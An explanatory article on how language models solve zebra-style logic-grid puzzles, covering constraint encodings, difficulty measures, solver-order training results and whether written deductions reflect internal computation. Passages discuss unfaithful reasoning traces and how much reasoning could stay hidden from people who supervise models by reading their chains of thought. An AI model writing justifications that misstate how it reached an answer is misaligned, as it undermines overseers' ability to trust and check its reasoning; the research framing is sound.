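# How language models solve logic-grid puzzles, and whether their written deductions reflect their reasoning

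## Logic-grid puzzles and the written reasoning of language models

A logic-grid puzzle is a set of clues about a row of houses or people that only one arrangement of names, drinks, hobbies and so on can satisfy. *Life International* magazine printed the best-known example in December 1962 and asked readers who owned the zebra, so people often call any puzzle of this type a zebra puzzle. Another name is Einstein's riddle, after an unsupported legend that Einstein invented the puzzle as a boy. Computer scientists have long used the puzzle to test algorithms for constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of variables, the values each may take, and conditions that an assignment of values must meet.

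Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually solve these puzzles by writing a series of deductions and then the finished grid. The deductions may or may not record how the model found the answer, though they look as if they do. Logic-grid puzzles are convenient for testing this because a conventional program can check every line.

### A puzzle with three houses

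Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, a benchmark of 1,000 such puzzles, give a small example. Three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in them, one to a house. Each has a different favourite drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. The milk drinker is Eric.
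3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. The water drinker is Arnold.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Under clue 4, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so milk cannot be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so milk is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Eric drinks milk, so he is in house 3. Arnold cannot be in house 1, so he is in house 2 and Peter is in house 1. Arnold drinks water, so Peter drinks tea. The photographer cannot be in house 1, and the cook is in house 2, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

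| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

The puzzle needs all six clues. Without clue 3, for instance, photography and gardening could change places and the other five clues would still hold.

### Candidate sets, and other routes to the same grid

A cell is one slot of the grid, such as the drink in house 2. A cell's candidate set contains the values still possible given the deductions so far. At the start, every drink cell has the candidate set {milk, water, tea}. Clue 4 rules out milk for house 1, and clue 6 rules it out for house 2. Neither clue fills a cell on its own, but together they leave house 3 as the only house that can have milk, so its drink cell is filled with milk.

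People who solve these puzzles on paper do much the same. According to *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark in nine Germanic languages, most people would need to draw diagrams of excluded combinations, but could then solve any zebra puzzle, though slowly. Much of the work is ruling out options. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) used a rule-based program with seven human strategies for Sudoku, a related number puzzle. Only two of them fill a cell, and the other five just remove candidates.

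A solver can also start the three-house puzzle with the hobby in house 1. Clue 3 rules out photography there, and cooking there would put milk in house 2, contradicting clue 6. House 1 therefore has gardening. Cooking cannot be in house 3, because there is no house to its right, so it is in house 2 and photography is in house 3. The solver has now placed all three hobbies before any of the drinks. Milk goes in house 3, the house to the right of the cook.

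A solver can also start with the people. Arnold is not in house 1, by clue 1. Eric is not there either, because he drinks milk and the milk drinker must have a neighbour on the left, so Peter lives in house 1. Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water, so Peter drinks tea. This settles house 1's name and drink before the solver knows whether the milk is in house 2 or house 3.

All of these routes use both clues 4 and 6 before placing milk, because without both clues, milk could be in another house. "By clues 4 and 6" is therefore an accurate citation for any correct derivation of milk in house 3, so it does little to show which derivation somebody used.

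### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A program uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Training consists largely of next-token prediction, in which the network is adjusted to give high probability to the token that actually follows in the training text. Writing a sentence such as "milk must be in house 3" takes several runs, one of which produces the "3".

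Each run of the model, or forward pass, goes through the same number of layers whether the puzzle is easy or hard. Each layer updates a vector of numbers at every position in the text, using what the layer below computed at that position and earlier ones. The transformer that Shah and colleagues trained on zebra puzzles has eight layers, while large models have dozens.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information moves up one layer at a time, so in a model with *L* layers it can go through at most *L* rounds of processing in one pass. A longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. To go deeper, the model has to write a token and read it back, which starts a new pass from the bottom layer with the earlier result as part of the input.

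He and colleagues measured the limit on a task very different from logic-grid puzzles, equivalent to tracking an object with sixty possible orientations through a list of rotations. Small transformers had to give the answer without writing intermediate results, although their training had supplied the correct running result at every position. A two-layer model kept track for about 8 rotations, a four-layer model for about 30, and an eight-layer model for about 110. When models could write the running result after each rotation, they solved every length tested, up to 128.

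*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth that writes *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) of size *T* can solve. Without those steps, the same transformer can solve only the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve.

A model's scratchpad, also known as its chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer and can read back as it continues. A trace is the scratchpad text from one run. (The word also covers the recorded steps of a solver, a conventional program that finds or checks solutions by exact rules, without a language model.) Lin and colleagues explicitly request a scratchpad by specifying an answer format with a "reasoning" field before the "solution" field. The order matters because a model can read back only what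 it has already written. To show every model what an explanation should look like, their prompt also includes a different puzzle with its solution and a short worked argument, which begins "Given Clue 1, we know Peter is in House 2".

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned a reward, which is often given just for a correct final answer. On logic-grid puzzles, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, wrote an average of 5,346 tokens that OpenAI did not show to users, while GPT-4o, an ordinary model of the same period, wrote an average of 544 tokens.

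Reasoning models are also much better at the puzzles. In the test by Lin and colleagues, o1 did best, solving 81.0% of them. A year later, in *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 96.04% on a subset of the same benchmark for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with only four billion parameters. The two figures come from different selections of puzzles, but language models can clearly now solve most puzzles of this size. It is harder to establish how the models get their answers. Cheng and colleagues describe traces that fill the grid gradually by tracking relations between people and attributes, as a real derivation would. They add that a trace need not reflect the model's internal computation.

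### "Milk must be in house 3, by clues 4 and 6"

Suppose a model writes that sentence and then the correct grid. The statement is true and the reason is good, but the model may not have used that reasoning to solve the puzzle.

The written deduction may reflect how the model reached the "3". Combining two clues is a short computation, and the layers could have carried it out while producing the "3". But the model might instead have located Eric first, in its activations, and then written the sentence about milk because worked solutions tend to open that way. Or it might habitually favour the last house. That guess would often be correct in a three-house puzzle, where whatever is on the right-hand side of a "directly to the left of" clue must be in house 2 or house 3.

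The model wrote "3" before it wrote "by clues 4 and 6", so those words cannot have helped to produce the number. They can affect only the text that comes after them. If the model did use clues 4 and 6, it used them inside the network or in an earlier part of the trace.

Researchers call a trace faithful when it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its answer. One reason not to assume that traces are faithful comes from work on zebra puzzles. Shah and colleagues trained one version of their model to fill in the grid in a fixed order, writing all the names from the first house to the last before moving to the next attribute. Its only scratchpad was the cells it had already filled. On the three-house puzzle, such a model would have to begin by putting Peter in house 1, a conclusion that requires combining clues 1, 2 and 4, without writing any of that reasoning down. The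 fixed-order model still got 79.36% of its test puzzles completely right. Shah and colleagues attribute the high score to the many small puzzles in the test set. Even so, a transformer can evidently do a fair amount of deduction, or something equally effective, without writing it down.

Lin and colleagues found gaps in the written solutions they checked by hand. In one case, o1 ruled out three of five houses for a person called Bob, then correctly placed him in one of the remaining two without mentioning the other. They infer that models sometimes guess, especially on large puzzles. This is hard to assess for o1, because its visible explanation is separate from its hidden trace, which may have included the missing exclusion. But they saw the same kind of gap in GPT-4o, which has no hidden trace, so the missing step either took place inside the network or did not take place at all.

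Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, study how much reasoning could fit inside the network by counting the longest sequence of dependent elementary operations that a model can run between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at maximum text length, the count is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest and 11,662 in the largest. These are upper bounds on what the architecture allows and don't show how much of that capacity a trained model uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are interested in the count because people hope to supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought. In a transformer, a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. Designs that feed internal vectors back into the network in place of words would loosen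 that constraint.

The constraint hardly applies to the three-house puzzle. Each value is used once, so there are only 3! × 3! × 3! = 216 possible grids, and a network could in principle check them all against the clues in parallel, which requires width but very little depth. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ grids, far too many to check this way. It may still have a short deductive solution, but a scratchpad is much more useful here than for the smaller puzzle. Even when a model relies on its scratchpad, the text can mislead a reader. The results of He and colleagues hold whether or not the chain is faithful or even readable. On tasks that need many dependent steps, the content of the chain has to matter, but the model need not use the sentences according to their ordinary meaning.

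### What a program can check

Logic-grid puzzles make it easier to study whether a model's written deductions reflect its reasoning. They need no outside knowledge, so a model cannot get far by recalling facts. Researchers can generate as many new puzzles as they need, and can make them harder by adding houses without changing the task. Each puzzle has only one solution, so grading the answer requires no judgement.

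A solver can also check whether each step follows from the clues. To check "milk is in house 3", it adds the opposite claim, that milk is somewhere else, to the six clues and searches for an arrangement that satisfies everything. None exists, so the step follows. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to run checks of this kind on the formal steps that models write during training. The solver also identifies correct steps that add nothing to what the model has already written, such as "tea is not in house 3" after "milk is in house 3".

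Having a single solution makes a logic-grid puzzle easy to grade but makes the model's process harder to study. All correct derivations end in the same grid, so the grid doesn't show which one the model used, or whether it used one. A mistake along the way may not show in the result either. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) points out that later steps in a zebra puzzle can remain valid when earlier ones are wrong, because the reasoning runs along several constraints in parallel. For example, a model that wrongly puts Arnold in house 3 can still correctly place gardening in house 1 by clues 3, 4 and 6, because the hobbies don't depend on Arnold.

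Checking each written step against the clues does not show whether the model used that step to reach its answer. The six clues fix all nine cells, so each of the nine statements that fill them follows from the clues, whatever came before it. A model that already had the whole grid in its activations could write those statements in any of 9! = 362,880 orders, and a solver that checked each statement against the clues would accept every order. To test whether the model relied on its written steps, an experimenter has to alter a step and see whether the conclusion changes, or look inside the network for the conclusion before the step appears.

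## Stating a puzzle as constraints and measuring its difficulty

A solver needs formulas, so someone first has to translate clues such as "the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker" into that form. Small mistakes in the translation can give a puzzle extra solutions, and the three-house puzzle contains an example. Formulas also make it possible to measure how hard a puzzle is, though the two usual measures sometimes give different results.

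### Variables and the all-different condition

Lin and colleagues describe a puzzle by its *N* houses, numbered from left to right, and its *M* attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute *a* has a set V(*a*) of *N* possible values. The variable x(*a*, *k*) stands for the value of attribute *a* in house *k*. The three-house puzzle has nine variables, one for each cell, and in its solution x(Drink, 3) = milk.

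No two houses may share a value. For each attribute *a*, the formula is

{x(*a*, 1), x(*a*, 2), …, x(*a*, *N*)} = V(*a*).

The left-hand side is the set of values that appear somewhere in the row. There are as many houses as values, so all the values can appear only if none appears twice. This all-different condition is part of every puzzle and is easy to overlook. None of the six clues mentions Peter, tea or gardening, but the condition alone determines their houses once the other values are placed.

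Lin and colleagues write the six clues like this:

1. x(Name, 1) ≠ Arnold
2. For every house *k*: x(Name, *k*) = Eric if and only if x(Drink, *k*) = milk
3. x(Hobby, 1) ≠ photography
4. For every house *k* except the last: if x(Hobby, *k*) = cooking, then x(Drink, *k* + 1) = milk
5. For every house *k*: x(Name, *k*) = Arnold if and only if x(Drink, *k*) = water
6. x(Drink, 2) ≠ milk

### A formula for each type of clue

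For clues about distance, it is simpler to refer to the house of a value than to the value in a house. Let p(*v*) be the number of the house that has value *v*, so that p(milk) = 3 means the same as x(Drink, 3) = milk. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, use positions in this way in a small constraint language for logic-grid puzzles. The clue types in ZebraLogic then have short formulas:

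| Clue type | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Found at | The tea drinker lives in house 3 | p(tea) = 3 |
| Same house | The musician drinks tea | p(musician) = p(tea) |
| Not at | Arnold is not in house 1 | p(Arnold) ≠ 1 |
| Not at (two values) | The musician does not drink tea | p(musician) ≠ p(tea) |
| Directly left | The cook is directly left of the milk drinker | p(cooking) + 1 = p(milk) |
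| Directly right | The milk drinker is directly right of the cook | p(milk) − 1 = p(cooking) |
| Side by side | The coffee and tea drinkers are neighbours | p(coffee) = p(tea) ± 1 |
| Somewhere left | Eric is somewhere to the left of Peter | p(Eric) < p(Peter) |
| Somewhere right | Eric is somewhere to the right of Peter | p(Eric) > p(Peter) |
| One between | One house is between Eric and Peter | p(Eric) = p(Peter) ± 2 |
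| Two between | Two houses are between Eric and Peter | p(Eric) = p(Peter) ± 3 |

The last two rows invite an off-by-one error, since one house between two people means that their house numbers differ by two.

Other researchers use different lists of clue types. Shah and colleagues use seven types. They have none for one or two houses between two values, but they include "at either end of the row", which is p(*v*) = 1 or p(*v*) = *N*, and a clue that places one person somewhere between two others. *MultiZebraLogic* has 14 types, and Flamant and colleagues have 30. Much of the difference in number comes from how people count. Flamant and colleagues count "Alice is directly left of Bob", "Alice is directly left of the dog owner" and "the Norwegian is directly left of the dog owner" as separate types, although all three are the same formula with different values.

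### The gap in clue 4

The printed formula for clue 4 covers only houses 1 and 2. If the cook is in either of them, milk must be in the next house. If the cook is in house 3, the formula requires nothing, although the English clue rules out that position.

With only the printed formulas and the all-different condition, the puzzle has four solutions. Clues 4 and 6 still keep the cook out of house 1. If the cook lives in house 2, milk must be in house 3, which leads to the intended grid (A below). If the cook lives in house 3, the photographer must live in house 2, because clue 3 rules out house 1, and the gardener must live in house 1. Milk can then be in house 3, which gives grid B, or in house 1. With milk in house 1, Arnold can live in house 2 or house 3, which gives grids C and D.

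| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peter, tea, gardening | Arnold, water, cooking | Eric, milk, photography |
| B | Peter, tea, gardening | Arnold, water, photography | Eric, milk, cooking |
| C | Eric, milk, gardening | Arnold, water, photography | Peter, tea, cooking |
| D | Eric, milk, gardening | Peter, tea, photography | Arnold, water, cooking |

Adding x(Hobby, 3) ≠ cooking removes B, C and D. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this missing condition in a footnote, where they write that the rightmost house cannot be to the left of any other and that this matters for clue 4. Anyone who copies the formula without the footnote gets a different puzzle.

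Changing "if … then" to "if and only if", as in clue 2, only partly repairs the formula, because it removes grid B but leaves C and D. In those two grids, cooking is in house 3 and milk is in house 1, so neither half of the formula is true for house 1 or house 2, and the formula holds. Clue 2 doesn't have this problem because its *k* runs over every house, so the formula applies wherever Eric lives.

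The position formula p(cooking) + 1 = p(milk) avoids the problem because there is no house 4 for the milk. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a quite different encoding that also avoids it. In an exact cover problem, the solver is given a list of items and a collection of options that each cover some of them, and it must choose options so that every item is covered exactly once. Here the items are the cells and the clues. An option that fills a cell also marks the value with its house number, and a value can carry only one such mark. Clue 4 would need two options, one with cooking in house 1 and milk in house 2, and one with cooking in house 2 and milk in house 3. The solver must choose exactly one of them, so cooking cannot be in house 3.

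Skaisgiris and colleagues have a language model translate the clues, and they use the number of solutions to catch mistakes. Several solutions mean the translation is too loose, as with clue 4, and no solution means it is too strict. A single solution is good evidence that the translation is correct, but not proof. If the model misses the "not" in clue 1 and puts Arnold in house 1, the three-house puzzle still has exactly one solution, but Arnold and Peter are swapped.

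### How ZebraLogic builds a puzzle

Lin and colleagues generate their puzzles starting from the answer. Their program picks *M* attributes from a list of 25, always including the name, and fills the grid at random. It then lists every clue, of every type, that is true of this grid. The full list contains far more clues than are needed to determine the grid, so the program picks a clue at random and uses a solver to check whether the remaining clues still have only one solution. If they do, it deletes the clue. It repeats this until deleting any remaining clue would allow a second solution.

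The random choice of which clue to remove favours simple clue types, so clues such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3" tend to be removed first. Without this weighting, the clues in more puzzles would directly state a large part of the grid.

The pseudocode that Lin and colleagues print beside this description doesn't match it. It contains a "break" after the first successful deletion, so a program following it literally would delete one clue and stop. The puzzles do fit the description. They average 10.4 clues, while even a three-house puzzle with three attributes has nine true "found at" clues and nine true "same house" clues, before counting any other type.

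The finished clue set is minimal, meaning that every clue in it is necessary. Deleting clues in a different order might have produced a smaller set, or one that makes the same grid much harder to find.

Each puzzle has two to six houses and two to six attributes, which gives 25 possible sizes. The benchmark has 40 puzzles of each size. A 4×5 puzzle has four houses and five attributes.

Flamant and colleagues work in the other direction, adding clues until only one solution remains and then deleting the unnecessary ones. Shah and colleagues also add clues one at a time, but their program stops when a simple solver that never guesses can complete the grid, and then it removes the clues that solver did not use. All of their puzzles can therefore be solved by direct deduction from a few clues at a time. Solving a ZebraLogic puzzle may require much less direct deductions.

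### Counting the possible grids

The simplest measure of difficulty is the size of the search space, which is the number of grids that satisfy the all-different condition, ignoring the clues. One attribute's values can go into *N* houses in *N*! orders, and the *M* attributes are independent, so there are (*N*!)^*M* grids. The three-house puzzle therefore has 216 grids, and a 4×5 puzzle has 24⁵ = 7,962,624.

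The number of possible grids grows faster with the number of houses than with the number of attributes. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 1,296 possible grids, while one with four houses and three attributes has 13,824, even though both have twelve cells.

Lin and colleagues divide the benchmark into four groups by this measure:

| Group | Number of grids | Sizes | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
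| Small | under 10³ | 8 | 320 |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ | 7 | 280 |
| Large | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 5 | 200 |
| X-Large | 10¹⁰ or more | 5 | 200 |

Nearly a third of the puzzles are no bigger than a 2×6 or a 3×3, so an overall score partly reflects performance on small puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues added 400 larger puzzles. The biggest have eight houses and ten attributes, which gives about 10⁴⁶ possible grids.

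For people, difficulty grows far more slowly than the search space. In a blog post about the benchmark, Lin and colleagues give solving times of about 15 seconds for a 2×2 puzzle, a minute and a half for a 3×3, and 10 to 15 minutes for a 4×4. From 3×3 to 4×4, the number of possible grids grows about 1,500-fold but the solving time only seven- to tenfold, so people clearly don't check the grids one by one.

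The size of the search space also doesn't depend on the clues. A 3×3 puzzle whose clues directly gave the houses of two values for each attribute would have the same 216 possible grids as the puzzle about Eric, Peter and Arnold, but it would be very easy to solve.

### Counting a solver's wrong turns

The second measure does depend on the clues. Z3, a widely used solver, first works out what follows directly from the formulas. When it gets stuck, it guesses and works out the consequences. If they contradict each other, Z3 records a conflict, adds a constraint that rules out the combination of choices behind the contradiction, and goes back to an earlier point.

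In the three-house puzzle, a solver that first guessed cooking in house 1 would meet one conflict, with clue 6, while a solver that first guessed house 2 would complete the grid without any. Because the number of conflicts depends partly on luck, Lin and colleagues run Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and average the counts. They describe puzzles with no conflicts as typically solvable by simple forward deduction, without guessing.

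Larger puzzles tend to produce more conflicts, and the language models that Lin and colleagues tested mostly struggled beyond about ten million grids or 20 conflicts. But puzzles with similar search spaces can differ in how many conflicts they produce. In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) built ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 puzzles with roughly the same range of search spaces as the original benchmark but substantially more conflicts.

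*SMTrap* (2026), a paper about using hard puzzles to make reasoning models waste computation, gives a more extreme case. It replaces seven of the 60 clues in a large puzzle. The old clues gave positions outright, such as "the Beer drinker lives in House 7", while the new ones are mostly about neighbours, such as "the Tea drinker is next to the Curry person". The number of conflicts rose from 290 to 5,720, although the search space stayed the same.

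A conflict count still measures difficulty for one solver with one encoding, and it may not predict well which clues make puzzles harder for a language model. *MultiZebraLogic* estimated how each clue type affected the cell accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on puzzles in Danish and found no consistent pattern across puzzle sizes.

Lin and colleagues say that harder puzzles need "non-monotonic" reasoning, by which they mean supposing something, following it to a contradiction, and withdrawing it. Logicians usually use the word for reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, if you hear that Tweety is a bird, you conclude that Tweety can fly, and you take that back when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logic-grid puzzles never work like that. Once some of the clues rule out a value, it stays ruled out whatever the other clues are, so the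 solver withdraws only suppositions. The abstract of the published version of their paper drops the term and refers to "complex deductive tasks".

Whether a puzzle requires suppositions depends on the deduction rules available. A solver who can combine clues 4 and 6 in a single step places milk in house 3 directly, while one who can apply only one clue at a time may have to suppose that cooking is in house 1 and find that this leads to a contradiction.

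### What NP-completeness implies

Lin and colleagues point out that logic-grid puzzles are NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

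The proof uses Latin squares, which are *N*×*N* squares in which each of *N* symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. Deciding whether a partly filled square can be completed is known to be NP-complete, and it is easy to turn such a square into a logic-grid puzzle:

1. Make each column a house and each row an attribute, and give each row its own copies of the symbols, such as "red in row 1" and "red in row 2".
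2. Turn each symbol already in the square into a "found at" clue.
3. For each symbol and each pair of rows, add a "not at" clue which keeps the two copies out of the same house.

The all-different condition prevents repeats within a row, and the "not at" clues prevent them within a column, so any grid that satisfies the puzzle is a completed Latin square. This is why Lin and colleagues can state that "found at" and "not at" clues are enough to make the problem NP-complete, without clues about left and right.

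The result describes how the work can grow, in the worst case, as puzzles get larger without limit. It implies nothing about a three-house puzzle, which a program can solve by trying every grid, and it doesn't mean that every large puzzle is hard. The solver that Shah and colleagues use completes all of their puzzles, and its running time grows only with the cube of the number of clues because it uses at most three clues at a time. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model of fixed size may need a number of reasoning tokens that grows exponentially with puzzle size. That concern is reasonable for the worst cases, but puzzles like those of Shah and colleagues have short derivations at every size.

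### English sentences and symbolic tokens

Language models receive logic-grid puzzles in two main forms, and success on one does not guarantee success on the other.

ZebraLogic states its puzzles in English. The prompt explains that the houses are numbered from left to right "as seen from across the street", lists the values of each attribute, and then gives the clues. The clues sometimes word these values differently. For example, "photography" becomes "the photography enthusiast", and "water" becomes "the one who only drinks water". A model has to match these phrases to the listed values before it can deduce anything from the clues.

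Translating clues into constraints is usually easy, but the English can be ambiguous. ZebraLogic's attributes include both "Animal" and "Pet". Skaisgiris and colleagues have their model label every value with its attribute before it translates the clues, because a word such as "cat" might belong to either of two attributes. *MultiZebraLogic* adds red herrings, which are true but useless remarks about the people in the puzzle. In the version used for its published results, one red herring was an interest in watching football. It appeared alongside the hobby of playing football in about 11% of the 4×5 puzzles with five red herrings. It has since been changed to an interest in watching ski jumping.

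The wording of clues can affect how well a system solves a puzzle, even when the formula stays the same. Flamant and colleagues trained a connection between two small language models, one of which writes constraints for Z3. At first, their training puzzles almost never included clues that describe people on both sides of a relation, such as "the Norwegian is directly left of the dog owner", or that combine a name with a description. Their constraint language could already express these clues. Adding 11 such types to the training puzzles raised the system's score on ZebraLogic from 20.5% to an average of 64.7%.

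Shah and colleagues state their puzzles without English. They number the houses, attributes and values, and write each clue as a relation type followed by the items it relates. The solution is a series of triplets, each containing a house, an attribute and a value. If drink is attribute 2 and milk is its value 1, then milk in house 3 is (3, 2, 1), and the whole solution of the three-house puzzle takes nine triplets. Their 42-million-parameter model was trained from scratch on only these sequences. Its errors therefore cannot come from misreading English, whereas on ZebraLogic a model may misread a clue and then reason correctly from the misreading.

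## Deduction sequences produced by a solver

The order in which a program lists a solved puzzle's cells greatly affects how well a model learns from the list, even though the grid is the same in any order. Shah and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same kind of puzzles with the cells in three different orders. It solved 91% of its test puzzles with the best order, which came from a solver, and almost none with the worst.

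### The solver's run on the three-house puzzle

The solver looks for small groups of clues that determine a cell:

1. It takes each clue on its own, together with the cells already filled, and checks whether an empty cell now has only one possible value.
2. If no single clue fills a cell, it tries every pair of clues, and then every group of three.
3. When a group fills a cell, it writes the value into the grid and goes through the groups again.
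4. It stops when the grid is full or when no group of up to three clues adds anything.

Shah and colleagues only outline the program, so the run below is based on four assumptions: the program takes clues in numerical order, returns to clue 1 after each success, applies the all-different condition throughout, and remembers filled cells but not ruled-out values.

At first, none of the six clues is enough to fill a cell by itself. Of the 15 possible pairs, only clues 4 and 6 together fill any cells, and they fill two at once. After that, the remaining cells can be filled using one clue at a time.

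| Order | Cell | Value | Clues | Earlier cells used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drink, house 3 | milk | 4 and 6 | none |
| 2 | Hobby, house 2 | cooking | 4 and 6 | none |
| 3 | Name, house 3 | Eric | 2 | milk |
| 4 | Name, house 2 | Arnold | 1 | Eric |
| 5 | Name, house 1 | Peter | 1 | Eric |
| 6 | Hobby, house 3 | photography | 3 | cooking |
| 7 | Hobby, house 1 | gardening | 3 | cooking |
| 8 | Drink, house 2 | water | 5 | Arnold |
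| 9 | Drink, house 1 | tea | 5 | milk, Arnold |

Solver order is the order in which such a program fills the cells. At each step, the program makes the easiest move available, though in this puzzle the first move is the hardest of all. A puzzle can have more than one solver order. Here, a solver that finished the list of clues before returning to clue 1 would place photography and gardening before Arnold and Peter.

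A fixed-order model has to start by writing that Peter is in house 1. In solver order, this step comes fifth, when Eric's house is already written down and clue 1 is enough to place Peter.

The solver could write down much more than the cells. Researchers have used four kinds of sequence, which would treat the milk roughly like this:

| Kind of sequence | What it would contain about the milk |
|---|---|
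| Cells only | Drink, house 3: milk. |
| Search with guesses | Suppose cooking is in house 1. Then milk is in house 2, which clue 6 forbids. Go back. Suppose cooking is in house 2. Then milk is in house 3. |
| Cells with reasons | Milk is not in house 1 (clue 4). Milk is not in house 2 (clue 6). So milk is in house 3. |
| Reasons added afterwards | Drink, house 3: milk. A language model that has seen this move then adds: "House 3 is the only house left for milk." |

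Shah and colleagues trained their model on sequences that include only the cells from the solver's run. The sequences leave out the run's two right-hand columns, so they don't show which clues justified each cell.

### Training on three orders

Shah and colleagues generated 320,000 puzzles, 20,000 for each of the 16 combinations of three to six houses and three to six attributes, and kept 15,000 for testing. They ran the same experiment on Sudoku with a network of the same size and 1.8 million training puzzles.

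| Order of cells in training | Zebra puzzles solved | Sudokus solved | Sudoku cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver order | 91.17% | 87.18% | 94.23% |
| Fixed order | 79.36% | 7.2% | 58.64% |
| Random order | almost 0% | about 1% | about 52% |

Each triplet names the cell before its value, so in next-token training the position tokens teach the model which cell to fill next, and the value token teaches it what to write there. When the cells are in random order, the model can't predict the next position, and it often has to produce a value that would take a long deduction from the sequence so far. Shah and colleagues suspect that training on these hard cells also keeps the model from learning the easy ones.

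The many small test puzzles can explain only part of the fixed-order result on zebra puzzles. Shah and colleagues mention puzzles with three or four houses and attributes. If all 16 sizes are equally common, these make up a quarter of the test set. A model that solved all of them would still need to solve about 72% of the larger puzzles to reach 79.36% overall. Unless the 1,000 puzzles in this comparison were unusually small, the network also did a lot of computation on large puzzles that it didn't write out.

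Shah and colleagues then tried beam search, which keeps several partial solutions instead of one, extends each by a token, and retains the most probable. Keeping five partial solutions raised puzzle accuracy from 91.17% to 92.04% on zebra puzzles and from 87.18% to 94.21% on Sudoku.

### Whether choosing the cell is the hard part

Shah and colleagues investigated where the Sudoku model went wrong by letting the solver choose each cell and asking the model only for the value. They call the model's accuracy on this task hinted cell accuracy. The model trained in solver order had a hinted cell accuracy of 99.02%, compared with 94.23% without hints. They infer that the model can nearly always fill an easy cell when given the cell's location, and that its main difficulty is finding one. They also print examples in which the model's first mistake was to fill a hard cell when an easy one was available.

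However, the hint about where to start also reveals that a short deduction exists there. A solver knows that a cell is easy because it has found a deduction that fills it. In the three-house puzzle, the only reason to start with the drink in house 3 is that clues 4 and 6 leave milk nowhere else to go, so someone who is told to start there is spared a good part of the work.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. Hints removed about five-sixths of the wrong cells, but Shah and colleagues found that one wrong value tends to lead to more, so a hint that prevents a single early mistake can prevent many later ones. Hints hardly helped the model trained in random order, which reached only 54.57% and couldn't reliably fill even the easy cells.

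The inference is even weaker for zebra puzzles, because Shah and colleagues measured hinted accuracy only on Sudoku. Beam search keeps several continuations, which should help when a model assigns similar probabilities to several cells. It eliminated more than half of the failures on Sudoku but about a tenth on zebra puzzles. Most of the remaining errors on zebra puzzles may therefore come from something other than the choice of cell, such as combining clues of several types.

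A better test changes the order in which cells are filled without changing the trained model. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) does this with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill blanks anywhere in a sequence instead of always writing the next token. On the zebra puzzles of Shah and colleagues, such a model solved 76.9% with the standard procedure, which does not prioritize easy cells, and 98.5% when it first filled the blanks it was most confident about. On Sudoku, a similar rule raised the score from 6.88% to 89.49%. Both higher scores beat those of the transformer trained in solver order and run without beam search.

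The choice of cell matters a great deal, but the diffusion model didn't need to learn it from a solver. It could predict values for all the blanks and start where one value was much more probable than the others, so its choice of cell came from its predictions of the values. The transformer of Shah and colleagues has to output a cell's position before its value, and can't change the position if no value turns out to be clear.

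The exact order seems to matter less than whether each cell follows from what is already written. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a similar eight-layer transformer on Sudoku traces from a solver that, whenever several cells had only one candidate left, filled them in random order. The model still solved 97.5% of its test grids. Their setup differs from Shah and colleagues' in other ways, including the use of guesses, but the result shows that a model can tolerate a good deal of randomness in the order if the solver picks only among cells that are ready to be filled.

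### Guesses and retreats

Shah and colleagues used only puzzles that their solvers could finish without guessing, which left about 1.9 million of 3 million Sudoku puzzles. They acknowledge that these are easier than problems that need backtracking, since any cell the model can fill is progress.

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, tested the Sudoku model on the unfiltered collection, where it solved 67.16% of the puzzles. The seven strategies in its training solver can solve only about 63%, so the model must have solved some puzzles that the solver could not. If it solved the puzzles the solver can handle at its usual rate of 87.18%, it also solved roughly a third of the rest. It may have learned deductions beyond the seven strategies, or it may have guessed well. Its output doesn't show which, because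 it lists cells without the reasons for filling them.

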